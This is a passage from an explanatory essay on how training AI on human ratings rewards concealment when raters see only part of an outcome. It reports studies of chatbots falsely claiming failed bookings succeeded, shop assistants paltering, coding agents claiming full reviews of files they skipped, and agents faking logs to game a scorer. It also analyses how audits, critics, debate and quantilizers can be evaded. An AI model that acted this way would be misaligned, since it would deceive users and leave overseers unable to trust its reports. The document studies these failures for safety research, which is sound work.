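The original study's first author defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. The critics answer that the paper never mentions it, and that anyone building a real system would try to avoid it. They tested only the general reward model. They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense,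 unreadable ones.

This criticism makes the reading experiment poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The experiment does show that a model can learn to argue well when its reward depends only on the argument and it can't find out the answer. The criticism concerns the training, not the raters' verdicts, so it remains true that people approved far more wrong answers afterwards. But the model was close to guessing both before and after training, so unlike an AI that closes a road to journalists, it usually wasn't hiding a truth it knew.

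The programming result is more relevant here because the reward depended on a small and predictable part of what a program does. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the trained models misled raters far less often.

### The booking that never went through

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback gives an AI an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe.

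In one set of conversations, the user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool it calls returns an error. The user sees the chatbot's messages but not the error, and tends to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentions it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead carried on as if it had never tried to book, or suggested the trip was a bad idea.

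This resembles the hidden software installation in the formal model, except that the AI writes the account that the rater reads. As in the news case, something went wrong, the rater couldn't see it, and training rewarded an account that left it out. But the chatbot didn't cause the failure, and a real customer would discover it by the time they reached the airport.

Other conversations were about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

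Another experiment tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. In conversations that resembled therapy, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence, but only 2% would give a thumbs-up for it. The trained chatbot encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It told them apart by background details, which suggested that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It still did this in versions where the details did not say that these users were gullible.

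In this case the user sees the harmful advice, but the developer may miss it. If the chatbot misbehaves with 2% of users, a random sample of 50 conversations will include none of those users about 36% of the time. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) detected no difference between the chatbot and the original model.

Filtering the training data had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding standard safety data didn't help much, even when it made up to 75% of the training data.

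Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but none of these experiments involved real users. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, a deployed chatbot, became extremely sycophantic after an update in April 2025. When a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, it responded with admiration. In this episode the chatbot said what pleased a user, but it did not conceal an outcome.

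### True statements that mislead

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant in a simulated shop. ("Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth.) The customer sees the prices of three products and asks for one with a certain feature, such as 5G. The assistant can look up the products' features, but the researchers controlled whether the data listed the feature as present, absent or unknown for the cheapest product. They tested Llama models before and after RLHF that aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction.

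| What the data said about the feature | Assistant claimed it was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b. All three conditions were equally common, so before training, 73% of the assistant's claims that a feature was present had support in its data, compared with 39% after training.

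The assistant had not simply become confused. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions, and compared them with what it told customers. They define an index of indifference to truth,

$$1 - |r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between how likely the model considers a statement and whether it asserts it. Someone who always tells the truth scores 0, and so does a consistent liar, because both keep track of what is true. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Accident is therefore a poor explanation for the false claims, and the comparison before and after training points to RLHF as the cause. It doesn't show that the assistant had a plan to deceive anyone.

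Most of the claims in the table are plain falsehoods, but Liang and colleagues also looked at paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a salesman might say that a fund has had strong returns and leave out its high risks. In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8% after RLHF, and vague qualifiers, such as "may help in some cases", increased by 26.8%. Paltering rose by only 7.9% in a set of 2,400 scenarios with many kinds of assistant, and by 4.1% in political questions.

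Paltering also became more closely linked to bad purchases. Liang and colleagues estimated how much the value of a customer's decision changed when a reply contained each kind of misleading language. The estimate for paltering fell from −0.49 before training to −0.89 afterwards, while the estimate for unsupported claims stayed at about −0.5 to −0.6. But the calculation did not control for whether the product had the feature. If an assistant palters more about poor products, part of the −0.89 is due to the products rather than the paltering.

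The counts of paltering are also less certain than those of false claims. A language model did the labelling, and when people labelled the same kinds of language, they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. The model matched the majority's label in 70–90% of cases.

The shop assistant has information that the customer lacks, and the customer rates the assistant before using the product, so the rating doesn't reflect the missing feature. In both respects this resembles the news case. But the harm at stake is a poor purchase, and the assistant describes the products but doesn't affect them.

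Training on preferences does not always make models more dishonest. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared publicly available models trained only to imitate examples with ones also trained on preferences, and found no significant difference in how often the two groups faked an answer instead of complying or refusing (p = 0.44). With only six models, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Faking an answer is also a different behaviour from describing a product to a customer.

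### What summaries leave out

The researchers could easily find omissions in the shop because they knew every feature of every product. An ordinary summary comes with no complete list of facts to compare it against. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a missing fact leaves no words in the summary to check. Every sentence may be true even though the summary omits a condition or a decision that changes the meaning.

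Their method changes one fact in the source and measures how this affects the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. Suppose we change a dose in the source from 5 mg to 10 mg. If the summary mentions 5 mg, its probability should fall sharply, but if it leaves out the dose, its probability should change little. Repeating this with several false doses makes the result less dependent on any one of them, though someone still has to decide which facts to test.

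*OmitEHR* (2026) automates that decision for AI-written summaries of hospital records. It first estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of the record in a summary, and calls this the sentence's salience. It then checks whether the AI's summary covers the sentence. If $S$ is the set of sentences in the record and $\hat{B}$ is the summary, the suspected omissions are

$$\text{TopK}(S; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{s \in S : f_{\text{cov}}(s, \hat{B}) = 0\},$$

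which are the sentences among the $K$ most salient that the summary doesn't cover. A larger $K$ finds more omissions but gives a reviewer more to read.

The salience scores come from summaries that clinicians wrote. If the clinicians regularly left out something important, the method would tend to treat it as unimportant. An AI that learned what matters from old newspapers would make the same mistake about killings that no newspaper reported.

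Both methods also need the full source. They can find what a summary of a hospital record omits, but not what somebody left out of the record itself. In the news case, no document mentions the missing killings. Finding an omission also doesn't show what caused it. To learn whether training on ratings makes summaries less complete, researchers could use either method to compare the same model's summaries before and after RLHF.

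### Reports of unfinished work

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own, often for hours. Their users may read only the final report, but the software logs every command. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real working sessions against these logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

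They also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Training on users' reactions would therefore discourage false reports that users notice, but it could reward the ones they miss. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, found that 10.3% concerned agents misreporting their actions. This figure likewise excludes misreports that users did not discover.

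A report of success is weak evidence that the work is sound. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents had to build on their own code over many steps. They reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed, but also in 52% of those that failed. If half of all steps fail, such a report raises the probability of a pass from 50% to only 58%. Two Claude models reported shortcomings in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

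In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) distinguish silence about unfinished work from false claims about it. They gave twelve recent models five review tasks, such as a security audit, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. The files always fitted within the model's memory for a single task. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. The researchers also planted defects in the files to see whether the agents would report them.

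| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents skipped files in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs were misleading, because they either didn't mention the skipped files or made a false claim. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models did not report incomplete reviews more honestly. When Grok-4.6 skipped files, its reports usually didn't mention it, and they made a false claim only 10% of the time. All of Opus 5's misleading reports falsely claimed a full review.

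The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Users who were falsely told the review was complete had no such warning, and their reports left out more than half the planted defects.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. They also used a language model to judge what each report claimed, but took the record of which files the agent had opened directly from the log.

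Developers also track this problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports published with its Claude 5 models, include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

An agent that skips a file and reports a full review is hiding a gap in its own work, so it is closer to the news case than the booking chatbot is. But its log still shows exactly what it did, while nobody has a log in the news case.

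### What the agents knew

Some false reports are honest mistakes, made because the agent hasn't noticed its error. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent tried to repair a database and told the user that the missing tables would now exist. But its code threw away every instruction for creating them, because each one began with a comment. The agent found this out only after the user restarted the server, saw the same errors and complained. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents overlooked their own mistakes when reasoning in 76% of cases.

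Agents also do badly when they have to infer a failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined what agents do when a tool they rely on fails to return a value. Depending on their instructions, they made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases. When the tool returned a clear failure message, the agents reported the failure honestly. Dishonest answers also fell about tenfold when the instructions included one extra sentence naming a failure state the agent could report. This is hard to reconcile with a settled aim of hiding failures, although an agent that invents a value is still claiming something it doesn't know. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, in which every model starts from the same known failure and only has to report it.

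The false claims of a full review are harder to explain by ignorance, because an agent working alone has a record of which files it opened. An agent that delegates to others may see only their reports and repeat them in good faith. Anthropic's card for Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, acknowledges that the model can pass on such claims without verifying them. But Opus 5 appears not to delegate unless asked, and it made many false claims in the main experiment, where nobody asked it to delegate.

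Whether training rewarded these claims is less certain. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may have favoured reports that sounded complete. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it tests finished products rather than the same model before and after training.

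OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing these claims by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet they still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Yang and colleagues describe a model, Qwen-AgentWorld, that learned to predict what software tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

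The lack of a check also seems to matter. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended, science-style tasks where no automatic check could expose them. Training that rewards apparent success could produce this pattern, but so could the tasks simply being harder to complete.

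There is weaker evidence that the chatbots intend to manipulate users. Williams and colleagues let a chatbot trained on the therapy conversations write out private reasoning before it answered. In this reasoning, the chatbot often showed a willingness to manipulate the user, but it nearly always justified this as being for the user's own good, even if it had to misread the user's situation to do so. It rarely stated a harmful motive openly. The chatbot had not written out its reasoning during training, so its explanations may be rationalisations of habits that training had already rewarded.

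Wen and colleagues tested their models with a detector that recognises flawed programs from a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than guessing on theirs. Perhaps their models had no deceptive intent to detect, or perhaps the detector recognises only the kind of deception that researchers deliberately train into a model.

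The clearest case of tampering with a record occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game the scoring of a hacking test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that agents expected the scorer to read the logs of their work and tried ways to alter them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. These agents falsified evidence they expected the scorer to use, much as the AI in the news case controls what reaches the press. But they were trying to beat a test, and the incident does not show that they learned to do this from training on people's ratings of outcomes.

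## Ways to correct the estimate, and where each fails

Researchers could expose the coding agents' false reports because the software kept a log that the agents hadn't written. Most outcomes have no such log, so designers have to improve the rater's estimate in other ways. They can stop the AI from choosing the sample, have a critic look for omissions, draw on what the AI knows, or delay the rating until the consequences appear. They can also leave the estimate as it is and limit how hard the AI searches for a high one.

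### Random audits

In the district example, an independent auditor could draw districts at random and send photographers to them. If the auditor draws $n$ different districts out of 1,000, the chance of missing all ten of plan B's atrocities is

$$\frac{1000-n}{1000}\times\frac{999-n}{999}\times\dots\times\frac{991-n}{991}.$$

The chance that none of the photographs shows an atrocity is 90.4% with ten photographs, as before, and just under 5% with 260. An auditor therefore needs to photograph about 260 districts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one atrocity. If only one district had an atrocity, the auditor would need 950 photographs for the same chance, and if 100 districts did, 29 would be enough. In a country of 100,000 districts with atrocities in 1,000 of them, about 300 would be enough, because the share of bad districts matters much more than the size of the country.

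An audit can change what training rewards even if it often finds nothing. Suppose raters compare plans A and B using random photographs of each. With 67 photographs per plan, slightly fewer than half of B's samples are clean, so B loses most comparisons and the reward model ranks A above B.

Surprise inspections work in a similar way. Suppose the AI normally picks the photographs, but for a share $a$ of plans an auditor inspects every district and the rater marks the plan on the full results. Plan B's average mark is then $7 - 10.07a$, which drops below plan A's 6 once the auditor inspects about 10% of plans. The rating scale has to go low enough to reflect the atrocities, and the AI must not be able to tell which plans will be inspected, because it could then behave well only in those.

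Random drawing fails if the AI controls which districts a photographer can reach. If it closes the roads to the ten districts where the killings happen and the auditor substitutes others, the photographs will never show the killings. The auditor could count a closed road as a bad result, which restores the 95% chance of detection. But if floods have also cut off 50 harmless districts, an audit of 260 would find about 16 closed districts, compared with about 13 from the floods alone. Chance could easily produce that difference, and treating every closure as an atrocity would also mean rejecting honest plans.

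The AI could also leave the roads open and clear the streets before the photographers arrive. Even if the AI doesn't interfere, the auditor can sample at random only from things that somebody has listed. A list of districts exists, but a photograph of the main square in a randomly chosen district will not show what happens in its prison.

### Looking for what is missing

A second AI could act as a critic, earning a reward for naming the worst fact that the first AI's report leaves out. This turns an omission into a claim the rater can check. If the critic claims that there is a mass grave in district 412, the rater needs only one photograph. The critic could find the killings with far fewer photographs, provided it knew where to look.

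Present AI systems are much worse at noticing omissions than at noticing false statements. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using 500 pairs of notes of medical consultations that differed by a single error. In 298 pairs, one note left out a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202, one note contained an added or altered statement. An AI judge read the transcript and scored the notes. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, it gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs with an added or altered statement, but in only 50–63% of pairs with an omission, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

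Rewording the instructions and having several judges vote made little difference. The AI did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. A more careful version, which also named the missing fact, caught 24.6% with 2.7% false alarms. Both versions had trouble when the note still mentioned the missing fact under another heading. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to AI judges.

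*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap when AI reviewers corrected answer keys. Each key had either two wrong entries added or two right ones deleted. The smallest model caught 71% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% of the deleted ones. The largest caught 86% and restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions per key when nothing was missing.

A critic rewarded for finding omissions will probably also raise false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists 37 cases in which an AI reviewer complained that a scientific paper lacked information that it actually contained. Designers can penalise false alarms, but only if the rater can check them.

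Karkehabadi and colleagues detect omissions by changing a fact in the source and measuring the effect on the summary's probability, without asking a judge whether anything is missing. Given one summary that mentions a fact and one that omits it, their method picked out the omission 76–83% of the time, depending on the model, in a test of only 80 matched pairs. Like the medical judges, it needs the complete source, but a critic in the news case would have to know about the killings from somewhere other than the newspapers.

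### Debates before a weaker judge

Debate, proposed in 2018, lets an AI system reply to its critic. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. A debater who leaves out a decisive fact risks having the opponent supply it.

Earlier experiments give some support to this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as showing that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but had no consistent benefit over judges answering directly when everybody had the same information. That is encouraging for omissions, where the judge hasn't seen the evidence.

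The clearest evidence that debate improves training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. In the ordinary version, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward the less the judge approved of the solution.

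Without the critic, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. That gain is only two percentage points, but the accuracy also lasted, which matters more when no true answers are available, because then nobody knows when to stop training.

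The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on nearly every problem. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but cut short some explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. The judge in this experiment could read the whole solution, so the experiment doesn't show that a critic would find a fact the judge can't see.

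Adding a critic does not always help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared a judge who heard only the defence of an answer with one who also heard a critic, using five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7–16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without testing them. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

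Debate also seems to help people. Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The low starting point partly reflects the design, since about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The final 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

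A persuasive style can sway the verdict in a debate whichever side is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they hadn't read. Each debater opened with facts chosen to favour its own suspect. In some debates the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, using jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to a first impression. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The data didn't show that the effect differed between techniques. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less affected.

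In the news case, one debater would allege killings in district 412 and the other would deny them. The style of the denial hardly matters if the rater can send a photographer to check. But if the road is closed, she can only compare the accusation with the denial, and style may decide the outcome.

### What the AI and the rater know

Designers wouldn't need a critic if they could get the AI to report what it knows. But, as in the diamond example, training may produce a reporter that predicts what people would believe instead of telling them the truth.

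Random audits would catch a reporter that merely simulates a rater who saw the AI's photographs. But a reporter that simulates the auditor would pass the audits and still deny any killings that the auditor's photographers would miss.

A learner can also correct the ratings for the fact that the rater sees only part of the outcome. If it knows she assumes ten pleasant photographs are typical of the whole outcome, it can lower its estimate of plans with such photographs. But different values can sometimes explain the same ratings equally well, as the formal model showed. The correction also can't separate plans that look the same. Suppose half of the plans with ten pleasant photographs are like plan B, worth −3.07, and half are like plan C, which has no atrocities and is worth 7. The best estimate for any of them is then about 2. A designer who uses this estimate will choose plan A, worth 6,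 and so avoid the massacre in plan B but also miss plan C, the best plan.

### Judging after the consequences

Raters often judge an AI before they find out how its advice turned out, as the customers in the simulated shop did. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried delaying the rating. After the customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that their new television doesn't show 8K video, and the rating comes only then.

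This works by removing the reward for raising false hopes. The assistant's words can change what the customer expects, and so change an immediate rating, but they can't change the television's features, which the customer discovers before giving a later rating. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can even come from the AI's own model of the world. That model's mistakes do little harm to honesty as long as they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

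The assistants were trained with simulated customers and then tested with 200 people. A purchase without the feature the customer needed scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | Satisfaction afterwards | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
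| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, so nobody could have used those ratings to tell which assistant was misleading its customers. Training on simulated outcomes in the shop also improved the model's results on unrelated tests of truthfulness, while training on immediate feedback made them slightly worse.

The later ratings still missed some mistakes. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would not lose satisfaction points. The chatbot that learned to discourage users from booking trips exploited a similar gap. The shop also had a complete table of product features for working out what the customer would discover. But a simulated future for a whole country would reveal the killings only if the simulator had information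 about them and reported it, which brings back the problem of getting the AI to report the information it has.

Waiting for the real consequences avoids that problem but fails if the concealment lasts. Let $c$ be the chance that the killings come to light before the rater judges. With $p$ and $h$ again the costs of preventing and hiding them, and $D$ the harm they do, prevention still earns $W - p$, but hiding them now earns $W - h - cD$ on average. The AI therefore does better by hiding them whenever

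$$cD < p - h.$$

With the numbers for plans A and B, the cover-up gets the better rating whenever $c$, the chance that it is exposed before the rating, is below about 10%. This is the same threshold as for surprise inspections. With a 1% chance of exposure each year, raters would have to wait eleven years before prevention got the better rating. A long wait also delays training and rewards cover-ups that stay hidden until the rating date.

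### Searching less hard

Designers can also limit how hard the AI pushes for a high estimate, which was Armstrong's own answer to siren worlds. He suggested, for example, that people pick 25 yes-or-no decisions that matter for the future and search only the worlds these lead to. That gives $2^{25}$, or about 33 million worlds, too few to be likely to contain one that happens to be a perfect fake. The decisions must not include switching on another AI that designs worlds to please inspectors. The argument also relies on good fakes being extremely rare, as they may be among all possible futures. They would not be rare if one of the 25 decisions were whether to let in the press, because keeping it out can hide a world's problems.

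Some theoretical results support moderate optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under fairly general conditions, that optimising harder for a flawed score always helps, always hurts, or helps up to a single threshold and hurts after it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a capable enough agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a stand-in for people's values, unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information. But it also proves that, however little information designers can supply, some stand-in improves on the status quo if they limit the agent's abilities enough. The right limit is hard to find because the ratings keep rising past the threshold, so designers need some independent measure of true value, such as audits, to find it.

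Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" puts a number on the limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of her work, describes it as an AI that doesn't choose the action with the highest estimate but picks at random from the best-looking few per cent. The percentage refers to a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. If the AI picks from the top fraction $q$, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any harm $c$ that is never negative,

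$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[c].$$

Picking from the top 10% can therefore do at most ten times the expected harm of copying people, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundred times. The bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful or how wrong the estimates are.

Suppose people draft 10,000 plans for the country. The rater judges all but one correctly, and the true values of those plans are spread evenly from 0 to 6. The remaining plan involves atrocities that are hidden from the rater, who values it at 7 when its true value is −3.07.

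| How the AI picks a plan | Chance that it picks the one with hidden atrocities | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all of them | 0.01% | 3.0 |
| At random from the top 10% | 0.1% | 5.7 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1% | 5.9 |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 10% | 5.1 |
| Highest estimate | 100% | −3.1 |

A moderate search gets nearly all the benefit at little risk. But if 100 of the 10,000 plans hid atrocities, those plans would fill the top 1%, and the quantilizer would pick one every time. Its safety depends on how common such plans are in the base distribution, and governments close roads to journalists often enough that a distribution based on human behaviour would include that tactic.

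*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example of the same problem. A system starts with an average true reward of about 0.31. If the score overrates outputs that were initially rare, a method that limits how far the system departs from its original behaviour raises the true reward to 0.60. If the score instead overrates an output that was already common, this kind of method can lower the true reward to 0.04 while the score ends at 0.87.

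Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they have to act repeatedly. An AI that picks from the top 1% in the table has a 1% chance of hiding atrocities each time, but after 100 independent choices, the chance that it has done so at least once is 63%. However, MIRI points out that quantilizers have an advantage over an AI that merely aims for a good enough result. That AI might build a second AI that maximises without limit, because doing so would be an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer would rarely do this if it is very unlikely under the base distribution.

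### Caution about unfamiliar outcomes

An AI could be wary of outcomes unlike any that people have judged, instead of limiting its search in general. One way is to rank each option by its estimate minus some multiple of the uncertainty, $\hat{V} - k\sigma$. In the earlier example with ten actions, a bad action with a very uncertain estimate came first about 90% of the time. If the AI subtracts two standard deviations from every estimate, the bad action comes first between 5% and 6% of the time.

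Caution works only if the AI knows which estimates are uncertain. It might recognise that nobody has judged a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces. But the photographs of plan B show ordinary, prosperous districts, much like thousands that raters have already approved, so the AI would calculate little uncertainty from them. If it instead treated every unseen district as a possible massacre, it would reject nearly every plan. Caution therefore works better against strange outcomes than against familiar-looking ones that hide a problem.

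### When the helpers share a blind spot

As plans become more complicated, people will probably have AI systems do most of this checking, as critics, auditors and judges. Many favourable reports can then look like much stronger evidence than they are. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of hiding an atrocity. Ten AI helpers inspect it. Each of them always passes an honest plan, but also passes a plan with a hidden atrocity 30% of the time. All ten pass this one. If their mistakes are independent, the remaining chance of an atrocity is

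$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3^{10}}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3^{10}},$$

or about one in 1.5 million. If the helpers are copies that always make the same mistakes, the ten reports are worth no more than one, and the chance is still 3.2%.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the new system isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, and the theory is wrong, their conclusions can all be wrong at once. The overall assessment may then be far too confident, even if every paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

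Shared error can come from three sources, even if no agent sabotages anything. The agents may have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data and reward model. The people who review their work share biases. And the research may all rely on the same methods and assumptions. Training makes this worse, because rewarding work that reviewers approve of removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they don't.

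Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that debate doesn't solve the problem. A debate breaks a claim into steps, so that the judge can settle the argument by checking one of them. But an overall judgement about safety has to combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, and existing debate methods have no good way to account for how these depend on one another. Their paper presents no experiments and gives no figure for how correlated different agents' errors are.

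*SLMJury* (2026) measured how accurately small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three 89.61%. If three judges of that accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. The jury gained almost nothing because the top judges made most of their mistakes on the same answers.

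Human judges' errors may overlap less than AI judges' do. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while adding more AI judges did not significantly improve it. Discussion was riskier than voting. On panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The opposite happened on diverse panels.

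The remedies can also fail together. Closing a road keeps out the auditor's photographer, leaves the critic's accusation unproven and may keep the killings secret until after the rater has judged. Road closures are also ordinary enough to appear in a quantilizer's base distribution. If a plan closes the road, passing all four checks is therefore closer to passing one check than to passing four independent ones.

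Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could reveal such overlaps. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, a second team tries to find them with AI help, and the researchers record which errors get past which kinds of review. Designers could hide atrocities in simulated countries in the same way and count how often every check misses one. The count would cover only the hiding places the first team had thought of.
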